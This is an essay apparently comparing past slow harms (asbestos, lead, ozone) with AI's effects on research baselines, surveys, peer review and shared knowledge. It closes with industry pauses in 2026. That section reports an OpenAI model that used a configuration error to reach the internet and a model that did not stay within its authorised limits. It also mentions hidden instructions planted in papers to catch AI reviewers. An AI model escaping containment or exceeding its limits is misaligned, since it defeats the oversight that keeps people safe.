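Asbestos companies also demanded conclusive proof from their critics, and some hid evidence they had. In 1935 the president of Raybestos-Manhattan, which made brake linings, wrote to a lawyer at Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos company, that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are". Companies including Johns-Manville paid for animal experiments at the Saranac Laboratory in New York on condition that they could approve the results before publication. By 1943 the laboratory's director had found lung tumours in many of the mice. He thought the experiment needed repeating with better controls, but died before he could do it. The report published in 1951 omitted the tumours.

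The people most able to protect themselves were often the last to learn of the danger. In 1949 a Johns-Manville doctor advised the company in writing not to tell workers that their X-rays showed signs of asbestosis as long as they could still work. A worker who knew the result might have changed jobs or sued. Lawyers for sick workers obtained many documents like this one only in the 1970s.

### The ozone readings that NASA flagged

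Nobody had an interest in hiding the Antarctic ozone hole. Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey announced it in May 1985, using ground measurements from their Halley station. A NASA satellite had been measuring ozone over the same region since 1978. In the popular account, NASA missed the hole because its software discarded the low readings as errors.

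NASA's software marked any ozone reading below 180 Dobson units as a possible error but kept it. A layer of pure ozone 3 millimetres thick at ground level measures 300 Dobson units. Pukelsheim (1990), in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, prints a letter about the software from Richard McPeters, who led NASA's ozone processing team. McPeters traces the myth that the software discarded the low readings to a colleague who gave a wrong answer on television.

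The satellite recorded how much ultraviolet sunlight the atmosphere reflected, and the program estimated ozone by comparing this with 21 standard profiles, which ranged from 200 to 650 units. The profiles came from past observations, so the program was least reliable under new conditions. Scientists expected CFCs to reduce total ozone by only about 1 percent a decade. Physics Today's *The Antarctic ozone hole* notes that no study had predicted losses in the part of the atmosphere where they occurred.

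NASA was about nine months behind in processing its satellite ozone data, so it didn't process the October 1983 readings until the middle of 1984. The team noticed a sudden increase in flagged values and checked them against readings from the American station at the South Pole. The station reported about 300 Dobson units where the satellite showed less than 180. The station later withdrew its figures because its staff had used the wrong wavelengths. Measurements from the British station at Halley would have confirmed the satellite readings, but the British did not send them to the international archive that NASA used.

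Bhartia and McPeters (2018), in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, add that correct figures from the South Pole arrived in October 1984 and matched the satellite data. In December the satellite team submitted a summary for a conference the following August, but Farman and his colleagues published first. The two groups had missed an earlier chance to compare data in October 1983, when Shanklin's letter to NASA about low readings at Halley went to a centre that did not handle the satellite data.

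NASA's scientists had a reputation to defend, but they submitted the conference summary five months before the British paper appeared, which supports their account. Farman remembered events differently. In an interview quoted by a reader of Gavin Schmidt's *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (2017), he said that the software was flagging about 70 percent of the October data and nobody was looking. He may have been right about earlier years. In *Discovering the ozone hole*, Kleespies (2015) recalls plotting where the program had failed on data from 1970–71. Most of the failures were over Antarctica, and in 1978 senior scientists discussed his maps for most of an hour without explaining them.

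Schmidt blames poor communication between research groups more than overconfidence in software. He thinks the delay made little difference to the Montreal Protocol, because several groups were close to finding the ozone hole.

### Whether lead dulled societies as well as people

Lead could in theory also have escaped detection by making people less able to recognise the danger. The evidence that it lowers individual children's intelligence is strong, and even a small average loss can make very high ability much rarer. On a test with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, about 2.3 percent of people score 130 or more. If everyone lost 5.9 points, the estimated average loss for Americans born in the late 1960s, about 0.8 percent would score that high.

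Whether lead impaired the judgement of whole societies is conjecture. University of Chicago Magazine repeats two popular claims, that lead contributed to the fall of Rome and that American violent crime rose and fell with it. Many other things changed in Rome and the United States over the same periods, and neither claim is about a society's ability to notice a hazard. No study appears to have examined whether countries with more lead exposure were slower to recognise dangers. Such a study would be difficult because exposure also varies with wealth and industry.

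The dates also make it unlikely that a decline in intelligence caused by lead delayed action on lead. Alice Hamilton and other experts recognised the danger in 1925, before most Americans had breathed much lead from petrol. The Americans who lost the most intelligence to lead were still small children when EPA began to act. Kehoe's rule, contaminated laboratories and the industry's control of research explain the delay well enough without such a decline.

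### Evidence that the harm had not reached

Patterson needed samples from before the pollution or from places it had barely touched. He and his colleagues found that ocean water near the surface held 3 to 10 times as much lead as deep water, which suggested that the lead had arrived recently from above. In Greenland, they sampled successive layers of snow and found more than 100 times as much lead in modern snow as in snow from before the industrial revolution. Bones from Peru, well over a thousand years old, gave him a human baseline. He first estimated that modern skeletons held 700 to 1,200 times as much lead, and Settle and Patterson later revised the estimate to 500 times. Barium levels had not changed, so decay in the ground was unlikely to explain the difference.

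Researchers measured the harm from asbestos by comparing exposed workers with people who had little exposure. In 1964 the New York doctor Irving Selikoff and his colleagues published a study of 632 insulation workers, using union membership records that the asbestos companies did not control. Forty-five of the men had died of cancer of the lung or its lining, compared with about seven expected from the death rates of American men in general.

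Farman and his colleagues could recognise the fall in ozone because measurements at Halley station went back to the 1950s, before CFCs had done much damage. They were meant to improve weather forecasts and test theories of air circulation, not to detect ozone loss. In the early 1980s, when the measurements seemed to show nothing new, the British Antarctic Survey considered ending them to save money.

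## Whether AI weakens the means of noticing its own effects

In some fields, AI has already made it harder to find an unaffected baseline and an undistorted instrument, two of the four conditions for detecting a slow harm. It could also reduce the number of people who investigate independently, though the evidence for that is weaker.

### Finding people who will work without AI

Within a year, METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests what AI systems can do, found it harder to compare developers' work with and without AI. In early 2025 it ran a trial to test whether AI made experienced developers faster, and that August it began a larger version with newer tools. METR (2026) reported in February that the second trial had not given a reliable answer, mainly because more developers were declining to work without AI.

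The second trial had 57 developers, ten of them from the first. They submitted more than 800 real tasks from open-source projects. For each task, METR chose at random whether the developer could use AI, then compared how long the two groups of tasks took.

This design works only if developers agree to do about half their tasks without AI, and some would not join for that reason. Of the developers METR surveyed, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off, but it thinks developers' rising expectations of AI mattered more.

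Holding back tasks makes AI look less useful than it is. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. With AI, five of them take 2 hours each and the other five take 11, so her total falls from 100 hours to 65, a saving of 35 percent. If she holds back four of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the remaining six take 57 hours with AI instead of 60, and the trial would measure a saving of only 5 percent.

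In METR's raw figures, AI cut the time per task by 18 percent for the returning developers and by 4 percent for the new ones, and both results are compatible with no saving. METR believes the true savings were probably larger but regards its data as very weak evidence of their size. It is considering running shorter trials with higher pay, using tasks that developers cannot choose, and assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. Under the last design, developers would be less likely to hold back particular tasks, but more of them would probably refuse to take part.

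The damaged baseline hid a benefit of AI in this case, but it could equally hide a harm. If the programmers who had lost the most skill were the least willing to take a test without AI, a study of those who agreed would underestimate the loss.

A baseline for disempowerment would be much harder to find. Kulveit and colleagues remark that there are no external reference points for it. Researchers can pay programmers to work without AI for an afternoon, but they have no second world economy in which people kept their influence to compare with ours. Countries that adopt AI slowly offer a partial comparison, but they trade and compete with countries that adopt it quickly, so they would be exposed too, like the Mexican villagers whom Kehoe tested for lead.

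### Misjudging one's own work

METR's first trial suggests that people can be badly wrong about how AI affects them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. They did 246 tasks, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each. The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 percent, but tasks took 19 percent longer when they could use AI. Outside experts had also predicted savings, with economists expecting 39 percent and machine-learning researchers 38 percent.

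The developers made this mistake even though they had reported their own time on every task. They did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so they never saw how long it would have taken the other way. AI may also have made the work feel easier without making it quicker.

The trial was small, and the true slowdown could have been from 2 to 39 percent. It also tested tools from early 2025, and METR thinks newer ones probably do save time, so the 19 percent figure is a poor guide to AI today. The trial is better evidence about how well people judge their own speed, because even a 2 percent slowdown contradicts the developers' belief that the tools saved them time. An employer who asked them would have recorded a 20 percent saving. People who were slowly losing skill or influence might be just as confident that they were not.

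### Surveys that AI can answer

Surveys are a natural way to study whether people feel in control of their lives or agree on basic facts. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) showed that AI could pass as a person when answering online surveys. Westwood, a political scientist, built a system that answered consistently as each of a range of invented people who differed in age, income and education. It passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 standard attention checks, questions meant to catch careless people and simple bots.

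That result shows what AI can do, but not how often people use it this way. A later study, described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, flagged fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16 percent of 400 from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Prolific, which recruits people for surveys, paid for the study and supplied the detection tool. Westwood objected that Prolific had a financial stake in the result and had not let outsiders examine the tool.

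*Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) argues that Westwood's test was too easy, because completing one survey is much simpler than keeping up a false identity on a platform that checks devices and tracks each account over many surveys. That distinction is fair, although the journal that published Westwood's paper rejected the reply, and one of the five researchers works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

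Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) made the most careful estimate of how many online survey responses come from AI, in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They first gave their tests for detecting AI to 211 people in person, and 2.4 percent failed at least one of the five most effective tests. On seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6 percent on Prolific to 41 percent on Mechanical Turk. If the tests catch every AI system and wrongly flag 2.4 percent of people, AI gave about 4 percent of the responses on Prolific and 40 percent on Mechanical Turk. The true shares could be lower, because people at home may fail a test by looking up an answer or pasting text.

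Some of these answers distorted a result about attitudes to AI. Zhang and colleagues asked participants how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 among the people tested in person. When the researchers removed the suspect answers, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, which was no longer clearly different from the in-person average. Someone who relied on the raw data would have concluded that the public was much more tolerant of this use of AI than it was.

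At present, cost limits the problem. An expert who knew all the tests built a system that avoided detection on those it attempted, but each survey cost $6.23 to complete and paid $1. The cost would have to fall by 84 percent for the system to break even, which is plausible within a few years. Someone who wanted to mislead pollsters might accept the loss.

Detection tests may also miss people who take part themselves but get AI to write some of their answers. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study in which 45 percent of participants tried to copy or paste text on a page with an open question, though not all of them were necessarily using AI. Human fraud is an older problem. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that many apparent bots were people abroad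 with poor English, filling in surveys for money.

### AI in scientific papers and reviews

By the end of 2025, most new biomedical papers probably contained some text that AI had written or edited. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, examined 1.2 million papers for words that had become suspiciously common. One is simply "these". From its use in 2018–2022, they calculated that 33 percent of abstracts in December 2025 should have contained it, but 50 percent did. Let β be the share of abstracts that AI helped to write. Even if every one of those contained the word,

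0.50 = 0.33 × (1 − β) + 1 × β

which gives β = 0.17/0.67, or about 25 percent. If only some of them contained it, β must be higher, so 25 percent is a minimum. By using many such words together and searching whole papers, Holzwarth and colleagues reached an estimate of 89 percent.

*Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) reports a very different result from another method. A detector flagged only 195 of 7,251 medical articles, or 2.7 percent. The sample goes back to January 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and the detector may have missed light editing. Only six of the 195 articles disclosed AI use, so readers cannot rely on disclosures to learn how common it is.

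Much of this use of AI is probably harmless, because improving a paper's English does not change its measurements. Holzwarth and colleagues found signs of AI in 72 percent of 2025 papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers, compared with 37 percent from English-speaking countries, which suggests that many authors wanted help with the language. In passages of equal length, AI use was also about twice as common in the discussion of results as in the description of methods.

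Invented references do more damage because they prevent readers from checking a claim against its source. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimates that four large collections of papers gained 146,932 references to non-existent works in 2025. Most of the affected papers contain only a few, so they are harder to spot than a paper that is false throughout.

Peer reviewers, the experts who judge papers before publication, also use AI. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) cites an analysis in which Pangram Labs, a maker of AI-detection software, classified about 21 percent of the reviews at one large AI conference as entirely AI-written. Reviewers have a strong reason to save time. Submissions to ICML, another leading conference, rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026.

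Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, tested at ICML whether rules about AI changed the outcome. They randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to one of two rules. One banned AI, and the other let reviewers use it to understand a paper and polish their prose, but not to judge the work. The conference accepted 27.0 percent of papers under the ban and 26.5 percent under the looser rule, and average scores were almost identical.

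The experiment is good evidence that the choice of rule hardly mattered, but weaker evidence that AI didn't matter, because many reviewers ignored the ban. In a later survey, 22.5 percent of those under the ban admitted using AI, whereas METR's developers openly refused to work without it. Pangram's software classed only 52.2 percent of reviews under the ban as human-written, compared with 37.0 percent under the looser rule. The software may overstate AI use, since detectors often mistake human reviews polished by AI for reviews written by AI. Even so, the experiment compared some AI use with more AI use, rather than with none.

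### How shared knowledge could erode

So far these problems affect particular studies. Epistemic erosion would go further and reduce the number of people who find things out for themselves and tell others. It could happen in the following way:

1. A person with a question reads an AI summary instead of looking at the sources or asking other people.
2. The sources lose readers, and their authors lose income, recognition and corrections.
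3. People who solve a new problem with AI's help keep the solution to themselves, since nobody asked them in public.
4. The public record grows more slowly and keeps more of its mistakes.
5. Later AI systems and later readers depend on that poorer record.

The loss of readers matters because readers catch errors. If each reader of a source has a 10 percent chance of noticing a mistake in it, the chance that at least one will notice it is 88 percent with 20 readers but only 27 percent with three. An AI summary of the source may repeat the mistake to thousands of people who never see the original.

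*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, models part of this process mathematically. It assumes that a good decision needs both general knowledge, which a whole community shares, and knowledge of the particular case. For example, a doctor needs to know how diseases work as well as what is wrong with this patient. In the model, people who make an effort to understand their own case also add a little to general knowledge, but get no reward for that contribution. AI advises only on the particular case, so it gives people less reason to make the effort.

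General knowledge also goes out of date as the world changes. In slightly simplified notation, next year's stock of it, X′, follows from this year's stock, X:

1/X′ = 1/(X + cE) + d

When the stock of general knowledge, X, is small, people must add roughly d × X² to it each year to keep it from shrinking, where d is how fast the world changes. They add c × E, where E is the community's total effort and c is how much each unit of effort adds. Halving the stock therefore cuts the necessary effort to a quarter.

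But people also make less effort when general knowledge is scarce, because understanding their own case is then less useful. In the model, the reward for effort is proportional to the square root of X when X is small, so halving the stock cuts the reward by 29 percent. What happens next depends on the elasticity of effort, which is the percentage by which effort falls when the reward falls by 1 percent:

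| Elasticity | Effort after the stock halves | Effort needed after the stock halves | Result when knowledge is very scarce |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 2 | 50% of before | 25% of before | Knowledge recovers |
| 4 | 25% | 25% | Borderline |
| 6 | 12.5% | 25% | Knowledge keeps shrinking |

Below an elasticity of 4, better AI lowers the long-run level of general knowledge, but a community that still has some can always rebuild to that level. Above 4, there is a tipping point below which people make too little effort to keep up with the changing world, and knowledge eventually disappears. Better AI raises the tipping point, and beyond a certain accuracy, knowledge collapses in every community, however much it had to begin with. Each person in the model decides better with AI's help, given what the community knows, but general knowledge declines because people aren't rewarded for contributing to it.

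In a summary of the paper, the MIT Stone Center calls for a temporary moratorium on agentic AI to rebuild public knowledge above the tipping point, followed by a permanent cap on AI's accuracy. However, when elasticity is above 4, the model's equations have a tipping point even without AI. In that case, a moratorium would lower the tipping point but not remove it, so if knowledge had already fallen below the lower level, withdrawing AI would not bring it back. The stock equation for CFCs has no such threshold.

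### Objections to the model

*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) points out that nobody has measured the elasticity. A value above 4 would mean that a 10 percent cut in the reward for learning reduced effort by more than a third. Such a value seems high for occupations such as medicine, where Acemoglu and colleagues themselves expect professional standards to keep effort from falling far. It is more plausible for hobbies and volunteer work on public websites.

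*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* also objects to the assumption that AI cannot produce general knowledge. AI has already helped scientists design new proteins, and the results are available to everyone. Acemoglu and colleagues tried a version of their model in which AI generates some general knowledge by itself. Collapse was still possible, but it left some general knowledge instead of none. Their result would no longer hold if AI could fully replace human discovery, though people might be unable to check what AI had discovered.

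In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins criticises how the model treats generations. Each generation is identical, makes a single choice of effort and then disappears, so there are no older people who go on teaching and none who simply enjoy learning. Robbins argues that including them would change the stability results. They would probably make collapse less likely by keeping effort above zero, but only while they were alive and people listened to them.

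A second model, from *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), concerns AI that pools people's beliefs and feeds the result back to them. In it, if the AI updates too quickly, no way of weighting its training data reliably improves what people learn. Separate systems trained on local or specialised data do reliably improve it. The danger may therefore depend less on whether people use AI summaries than on whether everyone uses the same one.

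### Fewer questions in public

The best-known data on public contributions come from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. Users posted 207,000 questions in March 2014 and about 1,400 in July 2026, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July*. AI cannot explain all of this 99 percent fall. Poleg notes in *Questions Humans Still Ask* that the number of questions peaked long before generative AI.

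*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared Stack Overflow with similar sites that ChatGPT should not have affected. Relative to those sites, activity on Stack Overflow fell by about 25 percent within six months of ChatGPT's release. This supports the early steps of the erosion argument, since people who once asked questions in public now seem to ask a machine in private.

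Whether shared knowledge suffered depends on which questions disappeared. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) reports that the decline in easy questions was almost entirely in topics the site already covered extensively, while the number of difficult questions rose. In the model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, every unit of effort adds the same amount to general knowledge. But if people have mainly stopped asking questions that others had already answered many times, counting the missing questions overstates the loss. However, *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) cites research showing that newer users left in the greatest numbers, and some of them might later have become experts.

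A smaller site for Ethereum programmers shows how hard it is to separate AI from other causes. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) reports that questions fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025, and the typical wait for a first answer grew from about 3 hours to 13. But the share of accepted answers written by the site's most established users fell from 53.5 percent in 2020 to 10.9 percent in 2022, mostly before ChatGPT was released.

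Data from Reddit, a much larger discussion site, provide evidence against a general retreat from discussion sites. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) examines communities whose questions a chatbot could answer. It finds no fall in posts and rules out a decline of more than 3.4 percent. However, the main comparison ends before mid-2023, so it does not measure the effect of later, better systems.

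### Warnings, checks and old records

Unlike with lead, experts and the public have argued about AI's dangers from the start. Zittrain compared it to asbestos three years before ChatGPT, and Italy's regulator blocked ChatGPT four months after its release. Universities, governments and nonprofits such as METR all study AI, so no single industry laboratory dominates the research as Kehoe's did. Companies with a stake in the results produce some of the research, and six of the ICML experiment's eleven authors work for Microsoft or Google. But one such company, Anthropic, also published the trial in which programmers learned less with AI.

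However, the 1925 dispute over leaded petrol showed that public argument is not enough without independent measurements. Authorities must also be able to enforce their decisions. By hiding instructions for AI in the papers under review, ICML caught several hundred reviews that had broken one of its AI rules. It rejected the offenders' own submissions, but the survey suggests that many others were not caught.

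AI can also help people find errors. Kim and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which organisers planted a flaw in a paper and only one of 79 human reviews mentioned it, whereas GPT-4 could find certain planted flaws. At another conference, 27 percent of reviewers who received automated feedback revised their reviews, and judges who did not know which versions were revised found the revised versions more informative. Citizens could use similar tools to compare a ministry's contracts with its spending, which few people have time to do by hand.

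Researchers can test an AI checker by planting errors and counting how many it finds, much as chemists run blanks to measure their own contamination. The test covers only the kinds of error that people think to plant. NASA's ozone program was least reliable under conditions that nobody had seen, and an AI checker might have the same weakness.

Many people and most American firms still do not use AI, so researchers can compare them with those that do. But the number of non-users can fall quickly. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that the share of biomedical papers without signs of AI fell from 81 percent in 2023 to 11 percent in December 2025. The remaining non-users may also be unusual. A programmer who avoids AI in 2026 probably differs from her colleagues in other ways, so comparing them would not isolate the effect of AI.

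Records from before AI will last longer. Exam papers, scientific articles and Stack Overflow answers from before late 2022 are free of ChatGPT's influence, just as Greenland snow that fell before leaded petrol is free of its lead. But these records become less useful as the world changes. Holzwarth and colleagues warn that projecting word use forward from 2018–2022 becomes "more tenuous" each year, because people may pick up words that AI uses often or deliberately avoid them. Researchers also cannot go back to 2022 to ask questions they did not think of then.

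Researchers can rebuild some baselines by spending more. Zhang and colleagues did so by testing people in person, and METR might do so by paying developers more. People who learned their work without AI will be available for decades, since someone who qualified at 25 in 2022 could still be working in 2060. But they can show what unaided work looks like only if they keep doing some, and many of METR's developers were already unwilling to work without AI less than three years after ChatGPT appeared.

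## Ways to keep withdrawal possible

Firms and governments can prepare to withdraw AI before anyone knows whether they will need to. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that handing decisions to AI does not by itself make a loss of influence permanent. People may still have the right to decide, something to replace the AI with, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Keeping any of these takes money or effort. The redwood forest in Arrow and Fisher's example kept its option value as long as nobody felled it, but the option of working without AI disappears unless people maintain it.

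### Practising without AI

Airlines have dealt with a similar problem for decades, because autopilots do most of the flying. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched off. The aircraft could still fly, but the crew held its nose too high until it stalled, and all 228 people on board died.

In 2013 the FAA advised airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, after finding an increase in handling errors. Three years later, the Transportation Department's inspector general reported that the FAA did not know how often airline pilots did so. From 2019, binding rules required U.S. airlines to train pilots in simulators on tasks such as flying by hand with unreliable speed readings.

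Practice has to cover judgement as well as manual skills. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they had. The pilots still flew fairly well by hand, but many struggled to keep track of their position without a map display or to recognise a failed instrument. AI mostly takes over mental work like this, so skills may fade faster in an insurance office than in a cockpit.

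A hospital or insurer could switch off its AI for a day and measure how long staff take to work safely again, how many mistakes they make and which jobs nobody can do without it. If it did this four times a year and everyone worked at half speed on those days, it would lose about 0.8 percent of a year's work. Hospitals would need to keep the AI on standby in case a patient was in danger. But a one-day drill mainly prepares people for an outage and can't show that they could manage for a year. It is also useless if the employer has already dismissed the people who did the work.

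### Keeping some people in the work

Suppose an insurer replaced 180 of its 200 claims handlers with AI and had the other 20 decide a random tenth of its claims without AI. At 60,000 a year each, those 20 would cost 1.2 million, a tenth of the old wage bill. If each handler could train two more people in six months, the insurer would have 60 handlers after six months and 180 after a year. An insurer with no handlers would have to find its first trainers elsewhere, and after a general ban it would be competing for them with all its rivals.

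Because the 20 handlers would get claims at random, the insurer could also compare their decisions with the AI's and notice if the AI began to reject more claims of a certain kind. METR struggled to get such a comparison because developers could choose which tasks to submit, but an employer can avoid this problem by assigning the work.

People in comparison groups without AI lose more where AI does the job better. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening with more than 100,000 women, radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual system of two radiologists without AI. At those rates, screening 10,000 women without AI would miss about 14 cancers that AI would have helped find, though some might never have made the women ill. Radiologists could instead read each image unaided and then check it with AI. That would preserve their skill, the baseline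 for comparison and most of the benefit to patients, but lose much of the trial's 44 percent saving in radiologists' time.

### Paper ballots and cash

The Netherlands withdrew its electronic voting machines even though about 90 percent of Dutch voters were using them by 2006. In October of that year, campaigners showed on television that someone with a few minutes' access to a machine could make it miscount. In 2008 the government decided to return to paper ballots. Counting takes longer, but the elections have worked.

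Giving up voting machines was easier for the Dutch state than giving up most uses of AI would be. Officials can learn to count ballots in an evening, and they had months between elections to prepare. The state also had no competitors that could win business from it by keeping the machines.

Sweden acted to protect its older payment system, cash, while people still used it. The share of Swedes who had used cash for their latest purchase in a shop fell from 39 percent in 2010 to 9 percent in 2020, according to the central bank. Since 2021 the largest banks have had to provide places across the country to withdraw and deposit cash. But the law did not require shops to accept cash, so people could have it and nowhere to spend it. In 2024 the government sent every household a booklet on preparing for a crisis or war, which advised people to keep a week's supply of cash and use it regularly. A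 hospital would be neglecting its fallback in the same way if it employed radiologists who could work without AI but never let them do so.

### Contracts and approvals that end

Contracts can make it cheaper to leave a supplier. Since January 2025 an EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, has required banks and insurers to make and test plans for leaving the suppliers of their most important computing services. They can plan to switch suppliers or to bring the work back in-house, but only bringing it in-house could reduce their dependence on AI as a whole. A contract could also oblige an AI supplier to hand over past cases and the reasons for each decision in a form that new staff could learn from. The makers of Fogbank, a material used in US nuclear warheads, left few such records. Suppliers would charge more for this, and written reasons cannot capture all the judgement behind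 a decision.

Time-limited approvals shift the burden of proof to the makers. Under Kehoe's rule, leaded petrol stayed on sale until someone proved it dangerous. The European Union approves the active ingredients of pesticides for a fixed period, usually up to ten years at first, after which the makers must apply again with current evidence. Regulators can extend these deadlines, though. The EU's approval of the weedkiller glyphosate was due to end in December 2022, but the EU extended it for a year because the review was late, and then renewed it for ten years.

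AI models change too quickly for ten-year approvals, so regulators could instead approve a particular use, such as deciding insurance claims, for two or three years at a time. They couldn't realistically let an approval expire if no one could do the work without AI, so they could make renewal depend on a successful drill in which people do that work themselves.

### Measuring human influence

Drills test single organisations, but people could lose influence across a whole society even if every insurer passed. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose indicators for the economy, culture and politics. The economic indicators include the shares of national income that go to wages and to AI, how many major company decisions are made mostly by AI, and how much money AI systems spend unsupervised. For culture, they suggest tracking how much widely read and watched material is made by humans. The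 political indicators include the complexity of laws, the role of AI in courts and security forces, and whether traditional democratic methods still change outcomes.

Statisticians already publish the wage share, but it can fall for reasons unrelated to AI, and laws were growing more complex long before AI. Counts of human decisions are easy to inflate, because they would include a claims handler who signs whatever the AI suggests. Inspectors could test that handler by slipping in recommendations they knew to be wrong. If she caught 18 out of 20, she would be exercising some judgement, but if she caught only two, her signature would be little evidence that a human had made the decision.

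Measurements should also lead to action. Britain had kept a register of mesothelioma deaths for 31 years before it banned the last type of asbestos. A legislature could decide in advance that if an agency's staff catch fewer than half of the errors planted to test them, the agency must let AI decide fewer cases until its staff improve.

### The pauses of 2026

AI developers stopped some of their own work several times in 2026, which is evidence on whether they can stop. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. They wrote that the world lacked such tools and that companies and countries were under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Within nine hours on 12 September, the four biggest AI developers all endorsed a slower pace,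 according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks in the summer after finding that GPT-6 Astra was extremely good at hacking. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, calls this an admirable and expensive decision. But she adds that OpenAI released Astra even though outside testers had told the company they could not tell whether it was safe. Anthropic announced in August that it had paused its riskier training environments (the simulated tasks in which a model practises) for several weeks.

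In September OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of them exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. The pause lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During the pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments, then fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October. Later in October, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported that they had found other weaknesses earlier in the year. They had not verified OpenAI's repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported in late September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

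Anthropic's next pause did not follow an incident. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Pre-training is the long, expensive first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that smaller-scale research continued and that dozens of engineers moved to safety and security work. Anthropic had sold shares to the public only 11 days before the announcement, so new investors did not stop it from accepting a delay.

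These pauses show that developers can stop training at short notice, but they are much weaker evidence that a company would stop for a year or give up a large part of its business. Each pause lasted only weeks, and the company itself decided when to resume. Both companies also kept releasing advanced models after calling for a slower pace, according to a Washington Post report cited in The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*.

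None of these pauses withdrew a system that people relied on. Dependence could even keep growing during a pause, because an insurer could still replace its staff with an existing model, much as if DuPont had stopped developing new gases but kept selling CFC-12. A pause helps with withdrawal only if people use the time to prepare. Six weeks is long enough to write an exit plan or run a drill, but not to train a claims department.

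### Who would pay

A firm that keeps a fallback pays the whole cost but receives only part of the benefit. Suppose that if the insurer had dismissed its last 20 handlers, a withdrawal of AI would cost it an extra 30 million and its customers an extra 90 million in unpaid and delayed claims. If the chance of a withdrawal is 2 percent a year, keeping the handlers saves the insurer an average of 0.6 million a year, and saves the insurer and its customers 2.4 million between them. The handlers cost 1.2 million a year, so on average the insurer saves money by dismissing them, even though society as a whole loses.

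If a law required every insurer in a country to keep the same share of trained staff, all of them would pay for it, and none would lose customers to a domestic rival that had cut the cost. The law would not protect firms that compete abroad. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, and they warn that the more value such rules sacrifice, the harder firms will try to get round them.

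AI developers face the same pressure. Rodriguez notes that OpenAI's 2025 safety rules let it relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that OpenAI published an essay on the same day as Amodei's announcement, saying that its September pause had hurt its competitive position and calling for shared standards so that cautious companies would not be at a disadvantage.

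Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants a law to slow it. Under his proposals, as described in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, except for safety work. Regulators could also block training or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. Anthropic's voluntary wait is 14 days. Amodei wants compliance to be compulsory, as it is in aviation and medicine, because a single company that refused could endanger the public. But his five principles all concern how companies build and test AI, and none would require a hospital or an insurer to be able to work without it.

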